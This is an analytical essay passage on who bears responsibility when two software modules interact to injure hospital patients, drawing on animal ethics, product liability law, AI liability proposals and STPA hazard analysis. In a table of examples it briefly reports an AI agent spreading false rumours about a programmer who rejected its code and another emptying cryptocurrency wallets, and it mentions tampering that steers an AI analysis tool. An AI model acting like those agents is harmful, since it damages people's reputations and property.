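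Not knowing what an intervention would do is a weaker excuse for leaving software alone than for leaving wild animals alone. An integrator can test a change on a copy of the prescribing system before using it on patients, but nobody can copy a forest. Some interventions could still cause more harm than they prevent, as switching the whole system off would.

Theories that start from the victim explain why the patients' injuries matter even if nobody acted wrongly. But they give anyone who could help as easily as the integrator an equally strong reason to help, so they don't explain why the integrator in particular should check how A and B work together.

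### Duties from creating the danger

Regan distinguishes duties that everyone has from duties that people acquire through their voluntary acts or their place in an institution. As Abbate explains, the philosopher Clare Palmer develops this idea, arguing that people owe assistance to animals they bred to be dependent, such as pets, and to independent animals they made vulnerable. For example, a company that builds houses over coyotes' hunting grounds acquires a duty to help the coyotes it displaces.

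Milburn uses the same idea to repair Regan's answer about predators. He agrees that a wolf that kills a deer in a remote wood violates the deer's rights no more than a falling tree would. But if zookeepers put the deer in the wolf's enclosure, her death violates her rights and the keepers are responsible. The wolf does the same thing in both places, so the difference must come from what people did beforehand.

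He treats this responsibility as a matter of degree. People who bring stoats to an island to kill its rabbits are wholly or at least highly responsible for the rabbits' deaths. People who rescue stoats from a sadist and release them there, because it is now the natural place for them, may violate no rights. Owners who let a cat roam are partly responsible for the mice it kills, though less so than if they had killed the mice themselves.

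Milburn's account also covers another of Cochrane's cases, in which a toddler who has found a knife is about to cut his sleeping father's throat. The toddler can't violate anyone's rights, but Milburn thinks somebody is to blame for letting him get the knife. If the child's mother is watching, she must protect her husband's rights whether or not she is the one to blame.

Milburn's account relies on somebody having created the danger, so it has less to offer when nobody did. He accepts that if a man strides towards a deep pit and nobody has misled him about it, his rights don't require anyone to stop him, although it would be callous not to. In a footnote he says much the same about road deaths. If drivers are careful and the state takes the necessary precautions, nobody is responsible for the accidents that still happen, and those accidents violate no one's rights. So if the integrator took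 every reasonable precaution, Milburn's account gives the ten patients no more than Regan's original theory did.

Palmer's account may give them more, because making someone vulnerable can create a duty even if doing so wasn't wrong. The hospital's patients now depend on B's check instead of a doctor's, and the people who brought this about have a duty to make sure the check works. The duty begins at release, before any injury.

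Palmer's account has the opposite weakness. People have made many wild animals more vulnerable by altering so much of the world, and if every such influence creates a duty, people must police much of nature after all. A filter's maker could similarly object that it has influenced thousands of systems it has never seen. Duties to assist can also conflict with duties not to harm. Sophia can't hunt and must eat meat, so her keepers can feed her only by harming other animals. One sanctuary that Abbate describes buys about 8,500 pounds of meat a week for its cats and wolves. Developers rarely face such a conflict when they repair software.

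### Two animals in one enclosure

Most of the difficulties in the predation debate don't arise for components. Components are not moral patients, so people may alter or delete them without wronging them. The victims are people, and they can't protect themselves from a medication list they never see. In two of the three variants, a developer chose to put A and B together, whereas nobody put wolves and sheep together in the wild. Checking a prescribing system is also ordinary professional work, so requiring it is very different from requiring people to police nature.

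Milburn's keepers are therefore a better model than Regan's wolf, but in their zoo one animal kills the other, whereas the hospital's modules injure a third party. Suppose a keeper puts two bulls in a field beside a footpath. Each is calm when alone, and the fence can hold one bull. Together they fight, crash through the fence and injure a walker. Nobody would have been hurt if the keeper had put only one of the bulls in the field, or neither.

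The breeders who sold the bulls are like the component makers, the keeper is like the integrator, and the farm that employs the keeper is like the hospital. Anyone looking for wrongdoing would examine the people who made the fight possible, not the bulls. They would ask why the keeper put the bulls together, what the breeders had told him and whether he had watched them through a fence first. If he knew that bulls often fight, he is to blame for the walker's injury. If he took every reasonable precaution, he may not be to blame, but he still has to separate the bulls and help the walker.

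The comparison understates the integrator's responsibility, because the integrator could read a specification of what each module does, while a bull's keeper has to predict the animal's behaviour from experience.

In the run-time variant, an automatic gate moves animals between fields at night according to how much grass is left. One night it puts the two bulls together. Nobody chose that pair, but whoever installed the gate knew that it would mix animals and could have set it to keep bulls apart.

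### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for injuries it causes even if the keeper was careful, but the keeper of a domestic animal is liable without negligence only if he knew that particular animal was dangerous.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard University propose a similar approach to AI, drawing on medieval English animal law. That law distinguished ordinary domestic dogs, dangerous animals with owners, foxes and wolves, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* The researchers sort AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can answer for them. The examples in the table come from the magazine and from an interview with Weinstock, Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

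| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a New York City chatbot that gave businesses false legal advice | Fox: an AI agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

Owners would be liable for harm done by their Pomeranians and pit bulls, and pit bulls would need closer regulation. Weinstock also wants AI agents to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and list their permissions and capabilities. A bank's website could then turn away any agent without a tag. For harm by wolves, he suggests industry-funded insurance pools, public compensation funds, or making the agents themselves liable, as corporations are.

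Weinstock worries about thousands of AI agents giving each other tasks until nobody can connect an injury to its cause. In the hospital, however, the cause is easy to trace once someone compares the two specifications. The danger there comes from the combination, but the Harvard scheme, as the two articles describe it, classifies systems one at a time. A only shortens a list, so a regulator would probably class it as a Pomeranian. B orders drugs, so it would be a pit bull. The regulator would then examine B closely and might never look at A's 30-day rule.

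Responsibility is also hard to assign when the programs have different owners. The two programs that drove up the price of the textbook about flies belonged to different sellers, and neither seller had arranged for them to interact. A tag on each program, like the tag on a dog, would have identified both sellers but not shown which of them should have stopped the price increases.

The common-law rule for domestic animals has the same limitation. If the two bulls belonged to different farmers who shared a field, each farmer could truthfully say that his own bull had never hurt anyone. After the first fight, both farmers would know that the bulls were dangerous together, but the injured walker would still have to choose between two owners whose bulls are each harmless alone.

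## Dividing responsibility among several developers

In the three-firm variant, two makers, an integrator and the hospital all contributed to the ten injuries, so the patients could blame even more organisations than the walker could. Each organisation can say that its own part would have hurt nobody without the others.

### Many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" to name the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision. He preferred to judge officials one by one, by what each contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He argued that holding the person at the top of the hierarchy responsible can miss the people who did most to bring the outcome about, and that holding the whole group responsible treats those who caused a harm like those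 who tried to stop it.

Neither easy answer helps much in the three-firm variant, because no firm is in charge of the others and the firms make no decisions as a group. An investigator has to judge each firm separately, as Thompson recommended.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Some of its software came from older machines whose hardware safeguards had prevented overdoses when the software went wrong. The manufacturer left some of those safeguards out of the new model. The programmers, the engineers who relied on their code and the managers who handled the first complaints all contributed to the injuries.

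Nissenbaum also warned against treating compensation as a substitute for accountability. Compensation starts from the victims' losses, so there is a fixed amount to divide. If the ten patients lost $1 million between them and the integrator pays $600,000, the other firms together owe at most $400,000. Blame has no fixed total, so if A's maker and the integrator each threw away a pharmacist's warning, neither is less to blame because the other did too.

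### Always someone else's job

Many developers seem to think that preventing harm is a job for someone else in the supply chain. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, including employees of eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors. Participants generally acknowledged that AI could do harm, but often did not think preventing it was within their power, ability or responsibility.

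Their reasons depended on where they worked in the chain. One participant who made general-purpose tools compared himself to the builder of a pipe-making machine that a customer uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demos from existing parts would not take full responsibility for the open-source framework underneath. He also thought the client who deployed the finished service had final responsibility for it. Closer to the users, a technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defence clients was relieved that program managers kept him out of conversations with customers.

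Widder and Nafus blame this partly on modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that programmers can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity is usually good engineering. It lets B's maker use a medication list without learning how it was compiled, but it also means that B's maker can miss a 30-day rule.

The researchers found some participants through existing contacts, and 26 of the 27 were men, so the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. They also can't show who is responsible, since a developer may be wrong about that. But the attitudes can make harm more likely. Suppose each of the four organisations in the hospital case would have a 50% chance of finding the conflict if it thought nobody else was looking. If they searched independently, the chance that all four missed it would be 0.5⁴, about 6%. If each relied on the others and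 had only a 10% chance of finding it, that chance would be 0.9⁴, about 66%.

### Four grounds for a duty

To avoid this, somebody has to know that checking the combination is their job. There are at least four grounds for choosing that person, and they lead to different choices.

| Ground | Three-firm variant | Run-time variant |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Both makers, the integrator and the hospital | Both makers, the developer of the selecting software, the catalogue's operator and the hospital |
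| Knowledge of the combination | The integrator | Nobody before the software first picks A and B |
| Power to change it | All four, at different costs | Mainly the software's developer, the catalogue's operator and the hospital |
| Profit | Every firm that charged for its part, and the hospital if it saved money | The same, including the catalogue's operator if it takes a fee |

Causal contribution rules out developers who did not contribute to the harm, but it does little to distinguish among the rest. Every contribution was necessary, so using the Shapley value to divide responsibility for the injuries gives each developer an equal share, regardless of how careful they were.

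Knowledge is a better guide to blame, and in the three-firm variant it points to the integrator, which has both specifications. What a firm could easily have found out must also count, or the integrator could escape the duty by not reading the specifications. Who knows most can also change, since the hospital may know more than any of its suppliers once patients fall ill.

Power to change the combination matters because it would be pointless to give the duty to someone who couldn't act on it. When several parties could act, cost is a natural way to choose between them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often make accidents the responsibility of whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 30 hospitals use A with an ordering module like B, and reconnecting the module takes an integrator ten hours at each, or 300 hours in all. If A's maker could add an exception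 for long-acting drugs in 40 hours, Calabresi's test would favor giving it the duty, provided that somebody told it about the problem.

Assigning responsibility by profit rests on a different idea of fairness, that those who gain from a risky activity should bear its losses. This is a good reason to make firms contribute to compensation even when nobody was careless, but a poor reason to give a firm the duty to check. If A were a volunteer's free software, its author would earn nothing but would still know best what the filter hides. Benefiting from the system is also not enough by itself to make someone owe compensation. The system prevents 40 other injuries a year, and nobody thinks the patients it saved should compensate the ten it injured.

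In the three-firm variant, knowledge and power are both reasons to assign more responsibility to the integrator than to either maker. The integrator can compare the specifications before anyone is hurt, and it can connect B to the full record without asking either maker for new code. In the run-time variant, the developer of the selecting software has similar power but knows only that some pairs may be dangerous, so its duty is to look for those pairs.

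### Components in product liability law

Courts and legislatures have also had to choose among these grounds. Their rules decide who must pay rather than who is morally to blame, but they show what each choice leads to in practice.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether companies should be strictly liable for AI agents or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. The same choice arises for filters and ordering modules. Under negligence law, a patient would have to show that a company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and caused the injury by that failure. According to Keith's *Panel* (2026), a news report on a discussion in Washington, the speakers thought liability might be harder to establish when several parties had modified an open-source model or nobody had intended the harm. Both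 difficulties arise in the hospital case.

Product liability offers another route. In the United States, the best-known rule about parts is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Courts often follow it but don't have to. It makes the seller of a component liable for harm from a finished product in two situations:

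- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The seller took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise, the maker of the finished product is liable and the component seller is not. The Restatement's official comments explain that holding component sellers liable too would require them to review the decisions of a business that is already responsible for the whole product.

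A's maker could not defend itself just by pointing to its specification. Under the Restatement, a design can be defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unsafe. An exception for long-acting drugs might be such an alternative, so the dispute would be over whether A's maker could have foreseen the risk. If the filter was not defective, its maker would be liable only if it had helped to design the combined system. Giving technical advice is not enough, but deciding with the integrator which list B should read might be.

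This gives component makers an incentive to stay out of integration, because the less A's engineers are involved, the lower their company's legal risk. But those engineers are the people most likely to notice that B needs the entries A filters out. A maker that refused to discuss its filter to limit its legal risk might avoid liability and still deserve blame.

The rule also assumes that software is a product, which American courts have often doubted. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that courts are starting to treat AI as a product. In 2025, for example, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed.

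The US Supreme Court considered a manufacturer's duty to warn about other companies' parts in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Several companies had made pumps, turbines and blowers for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work properly, but the companies delivered some of it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two sailors developed cancer. The companies argued that they had no duty to warn about asbestos they had not supplied. The appeals court had thought they had a duty if they could foresee its use.

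The Supreme Court rejected both positions by six votes to three. It held that a manufacturer has to warn users if its product requires the other part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The majority thought that the equipment maker would often be better placed to warn than the maker of the added part, which might not know where its part would end up. It rejected foreseeability alone as a test because manufacturers can foresee so many combinations that users would receive too many warnings.

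The decision would probably not help the hospital's patients. B needs a medication list, but not a shortened one, and A doesn't need B. B's maker would be more like the pump makers if its manual told customers to connect B to A. The case also concerned maritime law, so courts in other areas of law don't have to follow it. Asbestos is dangerous without a pump, so the sailors' cancers were not strictly interaction harm. Morally, it also seems a mistake to make responsibility depend entirely on whether one part requires the other. If B's maker knew that many customers used shortened lists, it should have warned them even though B would work with other lists.

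The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals more fully with combinations of products. It covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider, among other things, the reasonably foreseeable effects on the product of others that people can be expected to use with it, including products connected to it.

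That clause fits B better than A. A changes the information B receives, so a court could ask whether B's maker should have expected incomplete lists. B has no effect on how A works, so a claim against A's maker would rely more on the foreseeable uses of a shortened list. The easiest claim is against the integrator, because the combined system is also a product, and patients can reasonably expect a prescribing system to consider every active drug. A maker whose component is defective can escape liability by showing that the integrator's design caused the defect in the whole product.

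The directive imposes liability without fault, so a court can hold the integrator liable without finding that it was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, which is called joint and several liability. Suppose the ten patients' losses come to €1 million, and the firms would divide the cost 70% to the integrator, 20% to A's maker and 10% to B's maker. If the integrator goes bankrupt and each firm owes only its own share, the patients receive €300,000. Under joint and several liability, they can recover the whole €1 million from A's maker. A's maker then bears the risk of the integrator's bankruptcy instead of the patients, although it is no more to blame than before.

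### New rules for AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law therefore makes little difference to the hospital case, because nobody would claim that a 30-day rule acted autonomously, and the integrator and the two makers could still blame each other. The modules may not even count as AI under the statute, which defines AI as a system that can infer from its inputs how to generate outputs.

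A proposed federal law, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is narrower. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill covers operators that knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. In the terms used above, the bill bases the developer's duty on knowledge and power. It would not apply if two modules injured patients without hacking anything.

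The bill had not become law by 18 November, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among the proposals that the next Congress might take up. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it after the new one meets in January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then have majorities in both houses, but a Republican president who has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation will still be in office.

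Companies are also dividing liability among themselves by contract. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A similar contract with the hospital might let the integrator pass the cost of the ten injuries on to the hospital. But the patients never signed that contract, and an integrator that ignored a warning is still to blame even if someone else pays.

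### When software chooses the parts

On a Berkeley law journal's blog in June 2026, Anita Srinivasan argued that existing liability rules don't fit systems that select their own parts. In her example, one company's AI agent receives a request, divides it into tasks and passes them to other companies' agents, which may call on others, so no person chose the combination. The component-parts rule was written for fixed assemblies, so a court would have to decide whether the developer of the coordinating agent had "assembled" a product from parts it never specified.

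She sees similar problems with two other legal doctrines. An employer's liability for its employees depends on the employer having authorised their work, but here the chain of authorisation runs through several companies' software. Joint liability requires evidence of what each company's system contributed, and often nobody has recorded what the agents sent each other.

Srinivasan writes about agents, but her objection to the component-parts rule applies equally to filters and other simple modules, because the difficulty is that no person chose the combination. In the run-time variant, neither maker helped combine A with B, so each would be liable under section 5 only if its module was defective on its own.

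The objection is weaker against the developer of the selecting software, because a court could treat that software and its catalogue as the finished product. The developer designed the procedure that selected A and B, even though it didn't select them itself, and a procedure that combines medical modules without checking their compatibility may be a defective design. The objection is stronger if the software can use any module on the internet, including ones written after its release, because it is then much less clear where the product ends.

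Fixed rules also make the evidence easier to collect. An investigator who knows which versions of A and B ran can run them again on the same patient's record and reproduce the dangerous order, whereas a language model might respond differently each time. But the investigator first needs to know that the software picked A and B.

Srinivasan suggests that legislators say explicitly how to divide liability in such cases. They could choose joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption suits the run-time variant well because the developer of the selecting software has the most power over the combination. That developer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that A's maker had described its filter falsely in the catalogue. But the presumption only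 settles who has to prove what in court. A developer that took every reasonable precaution might fail to prove it and have to pay without deserving any blame.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that the law on injuries has a more general gap, because it assumes harm comes either from a tool under somebody's control or from a person, and modern AI is neither. This gap doesn't arise in the hospital case, because modules A and B are clearly tools. The law's assumption fails there because no one identifiable person or company controls the tool. The paper proposes drawing a graph of how people, organisations and AI systems influenced each other, and using an AI's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence about the humans behind it. For modules this simple, only the safety features would be informative. B's conflict check, for example, shows that its maker knew some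 drugs were dangerous together.

### A claimed limit on accountability

Some researchers have tried to settle the division of responsibility mathematically. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that, within their model, nobody can fully assign responsibility for some outcomes once AI systems are autonomous enough. An acceptable division has to meet four requirements:

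1. Only those who causally contributed to an outcome bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one share is large enough to matter.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI systems influence each other. For each AI system in a loop, the model multiplies two measures: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let a be the lowest such product in the loop and n the number of participants, both human and artificial. Some outcomes depend only on the loop, so only its participants can share responsibility for them. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that none of the participants can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − a, because each has to predict what an autonomous system will do. Their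 shares therefore add up to at most

n(1 − a).

The fourth requirement is that the shares add up to 1, which is impossible if a is greater than 1 − 1/n. With three participants, this threshold is about 0.667. In the paper's example of automated trading, a is 0.621, so the shares can still add up to 1. If a rises to 0.7, they can add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

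The hospital can contain such a loop. A reads the pharmacy's records, B orders a drug from A's list, and a pharmacist dispenses it, which changes the records. But the hospital approved both rules, and the modules do nothing else, so *a* is zero. Even if B's ten dangerous orders counted as unapproved, they would be a tiny fraction of its orders. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to components without autonomy. It also doesn't apply to the paper's own medical example, where a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender work with a physician and *a* is only 0.175.

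Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that full accountability is always possible below the threshold, but their proof assumes that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1. Low autonomy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the model included the three firms, and that before release each maker could foresee a 1% chance of these injuries and the integrator a 2% chance. The second requirement would then limit their combined responsibility to 4%, leaving 96% unassigned even though no part of the system had any autonomy. The paper's tests on 3,000 simulated systems don't address this problem, because they check only that the program behaves as the formulas predict.

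The second requirement is also hard to accept as a principle of blame. Suppose someone loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The shooter can foresee only a one-in-six chance of killing the stranger, but if the stranger dies, the shooter is not just one-sixth responsible. Foresight matters because it gives people a reason to act differently, and even a small chance of a terrible result can be a strong enough reason.

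The fourth requirement assumes that responsibility is a fixed quantity, like the patients' losses. The paper cites joint and several liability to support this assumption, but that doctrine lets a victim recover everything from any one defendant. Kiener and Floridi both hold that several people can each be responsible for the whole of a harm. If they are right, the shares don't have to add up to 1, and the impossibility no longer follows.

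The paper's rule is also hard to apply to developers. The participants in its examples are the people and AI systems at work, such as physicians and diagnostic models, and the rule assigns some of the responsibility to the models, but software can't pay compensation or deserve blame. If module A were assigned a third of the responsibility for the ten injuries, the arithmetic would be correct, but the patients would have nobody to hold responsible for that third.

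### A formula for dividing responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, avoid this last problem by assigning responsibility only to people and organisations. They start with a list that matches each technical component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. They then measure a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm as things happened, minus its probability if that party's decisions were removed or replaced by neutral ones:

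contribution = P(harm) − P(harm without the party's decisions).

For one of the ten patients, the injury was certain given everything that happened, and it would not have occurred if A, B or the connection between them had been absent. Each maker's contribution is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, and so is the integrator's. The list of components has to include the connection, or the calculation might leave out the integrator.

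The contributions alone can't divide the responsibility, since all three are equal and they add up to 3, so the division also depends on foreseeability. A party's share is proportional to its contribution if a reasonably informed firm in its position could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. This is an objective standard, so the integrator can't reduce its share by not reading the specifications. Institutions, such as regulators and certification bodies, bear whatever responsibility the parties don't. Leaving the hospital aside, the possible results are as follows.

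| Who could reasonably have foreseen the injury | A's maker | B's maker | Integrator | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the integrator | 0 | 0 | Up to 1 | The rest |
| A's maker and the integrator | Up to ½ | 0 | The same as A's maker | The rest |
| All three firms | Up to ⅓ | Up to ⅓ | Up to ⅓ | The rest |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The words "up to" reflect a gap in the definitions. The shares of the firms and the institutions must add up to 1, but the institutions' share is defined only as whatever is left. If only the integrator could have foreseen the injuries, the definitions don't determine whether it bears all the responsibility or bears 30% and institutions bear the other 70%, and the formula allows both.

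The responsibility tensor is a larger table with a separate entry for each party, each harm and each aspect of responsibility, such as law, morality or professional practice. A party's overall share is a weighted average of its entries. With equal weights, an integrator that scored 0.8 for law and 0.4 for morality would have a share of 0.6. The separate entries are useful because a court could find the integrator strictly liable although nobody there did anything blameworthy, and the average hides that difference. Hu and colleagues leave the weights to be set for each use, and they accept that people, not software, have to judge foreseeability and obligation.

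In one of the paper's examples, a program monitors an AI agent as it browses the web and flags patterns that often come before a failed task, such as a misdirected search or a jump to an outside search engine. The paper attributes the misdirected search to the developer of the search skill, and the jump to the platform's operator for failing to restrict where the agent could go. The monitor estimates only how likely the task is to fail, so the conclusion that a company was negligent depends on the researchers' own judgement.

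The formula also treats harm as either foreseeable or not, with no degrees in between. If A's maker had received a letter describing the exact conflict, and the integrator could have found it only by carefully comparing the specifications, their shares would still be equal, though most people would blame A's maker more. When either of two modules alone is enough to injure the same patients, removing one changes nothing, so both makers' contributions are zero and neither would bear any responsibility, even if both had known of the danger.

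The last row, in which nobody could have foreseen the injuries, matters most for the hospital. The formula gives all responsibility to institutions in this case, but Hu and colleagues say that institutions bear it only if they had the authority and ability to close the gap and failed to do so. A regulator that could have required integrators to test their combinations might qualify. If no regulator had that power, or if the required tests would also have missed the conflict, the formula still assigns institutions a share of 1, but no one bears it.

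## What a duty concerning interactions would require

Before anyone can say that the firms took reasonable care and still missed the conflict, someone has to say what reasonable care involves. A duty concerning interactions could require developers to do six things:

1. Look for combinations of components that might be dangerous.
2. Test those combinations.
3. Tell other developers what each component assumes and leaves out.
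4. Monitor the system after release.
5. Stop or separate components that turn out to be dangerous together.
6. Repair the harm.

In the three-firm variant, the integrator is responsible for most of this work, but A's maker is in the best position to tell others what its filter hides. Kroll and colleagues show what can happen when a developer moves a part to a new setting without disclosing the differences. Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and argued to regulators that its success in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, pilots did not know this, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The duty also requires the integrator to read A's specification, not just collect and file it. Kroll and colleagues warn that some organisations carry out risk management procedures without reducing any risk.

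### Hazard analysis in four steps

A developer could look for dangerous combinations by considering each pair of modules in turn. Leveson, who holds that safety is a property of the whole system, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the harm instead. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In the hospital, the loss is an injury to a patient, and the hazard is an order for a drug that conflicts with one still active in the patient's body. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the system must never order a drug that conflicts with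 an active one. Neither the hazard nor the constraint mentions A or B. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, because analysts who decide early that one component is the cause may overlook other causes.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what and what information comes back. Module B controls the orders, and pharmacists and nurses carry them out. Information about the patient's drugs travels from the pharmacy's records through A to the medication list, where B reads it. The diagram shows that A is B's only source of information about the patient's drugs.

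Analysts then consider how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, shown in the table for B's order of the standard drug.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | B orders nothing for a patient who needs the drug and has no conflicting one |
| Given | B orders the drug while a conflicting drug is still active |
| Too early, too late or out of order | B places the order before the pharmacy has recorded an injection from the same day |
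| Continued too long or stopped too soon | A repeat order continues after the patient starts the injection |

Analysts have to include an unsafe action even if the system has a safeguard against it, since the safeguard may fail. They therefore can't skip the second row just because B checks for conflicts.

In the last step, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. A controller acts on a picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. B's process model is the visible list. A process model can be wrong because information arrives late, never arrives or is false, or because the controller misreads it. So the analysts look for ways in which a drug could be active but missing from the list. One is A's 30-day rule. Another is that the drug came from a different hospital, so the local pharmacy never dispensed it. A does not cause this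 second gap, and no test of A and B together would have revealed it.

The analysis produces a requirement that B receive data on every drug that is still active, no matter when the pharmacy dispensed it. The integrator can then connect B to the full record before any testing.

The results of STPA depend on who takes part. A pharmacist would know that some drugs last longer than 30 days, but a team of programmers might not. The search for causes is also open-ended. Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal method in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly because newcomers get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

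*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) describes Massachusetts General Hospital's use of the method. The hospital had begun to offer a treatment in which staff scan the patient at each session and adjust the radiation plan on the spot. The treatment machine and the hospital's records system came from different manufacturers. A team of seven listed 119 control actions and found 496 ways they could be unsafe. Existing checks would probably have caught 257 of these, so the team concentrated on the other 239. Many of the 496 arose where staff had to move information between systems. For example, a therapist might forget to enter a patient's setup instructions in the treatment system.

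The hospital responded with more training, a team meeting before each treatment and a review afterwards. Treatments began before the analysis was finished, so Foote and colleagues could not measure whether these steps reduced errors. Their study is good evidence that STPA finds dangers in how one company's software interacts with another's, but it doesn't show how many injuries the method prevents.

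The team met for an hour a month for a year and worked for several hours between meetings. If each of the seven members gave five hours a month, the analysis took 7 × 5 × 12 = 420 hours. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA costs much less than older methods, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost as the main limit on its use. The paper describes a tool that gives part of the work to a language model, and then applies STPA to the tool. That analysis found new hazards, such as a system description that has been tampered with to steer the analysis. An integrator that used such a tool would also have to check the tool.

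### Too many combinations

Critics may object that the duty is impossible to meet. Twenty modules form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. The duty is even harder to meet for software that revises itself. Zhang and colleagues count combinations across the three kinds of component in their experiment. With ten stored items of each kind, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 sets of three. Adding one more item creates another 120 combinations.

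If people can have a duty only to do what they are able to do, nobody has a duty to test everything. But a duty of care requires only reasonable steps, and the American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide which steps are reasonable. In 1947 he had to decide who should pay after a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. On his formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss.

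Suppose an integrator with 20 modules can expect ten injuries in the first year if it checks nothing, and each injury costs £20,000. The expected loss is £200,000. Testing one pair of modules costs £2,000, and only 12 of the 190 pairs share patient data.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 190 pairs | £380,000 | £200,000 |
| Test the 12 pairs that share patient data | £24,000 | £200,000 |

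Under the formula, the integrator must run the 12 tests if they would prevent more than 12% of the loss (24,000 ÷ 200,000), or 1.2 injuries. The integrator does not have to test every pair.

Testing the other 178 pairs would cost a further £356,000 and could prevent only the injuries that the first 12 tests missed. If the 12 tests prevented nine of the ten injuries, the remaining tests could save at most £20,000 a year. But over five years the expected loss is £1 million. If the 12 tests prevented only half of it, the other 178 could save up to £500,000, and an integrator that skipped them might then be careless.

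Shared patient data is also an imperfect sign that an interaction between modules is dangerous. Two modules that exchange no data may still slow each other down by competing for the same server, and a late order can injure someone. An integrator that relied on shared data to identify dangerous interactions would have to look for exceptions.

The objection also assumes a fixed number of modules, but the integrator chose that number and can build a smaller system if it can't afford to examine this one. Ten modules form only 45 pairs, which would cost £90,000 to test.

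### Weighing injuries against money

Hand's formula gives equal weight to £24,000 of the integrator's money and £24,000 worth of a patient's injuries. Rights-based critics reject this, because the patient suffers the injury while someone else keeps the savings. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where he is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. Likewise, if the hospital passed on the cost of the 178 further tests to its 50,000 patients, each would pay about £7, which is a much smaller loss than an injury.

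That reasoning is harder to apply to risks than to a man who is already in pain, because a ban on every risk would forbid driving to work. The British judge Lord Reid suggested a middle course in 1951, in a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball on the road outside a ground. He thought a court should consider how likely an injury was and how serious it would be, but not how difficult it was to prevent. In his view, a club that can't play without creating a substantial risk shouldn't play there. The woman lost her case because balls rarely reached the road.

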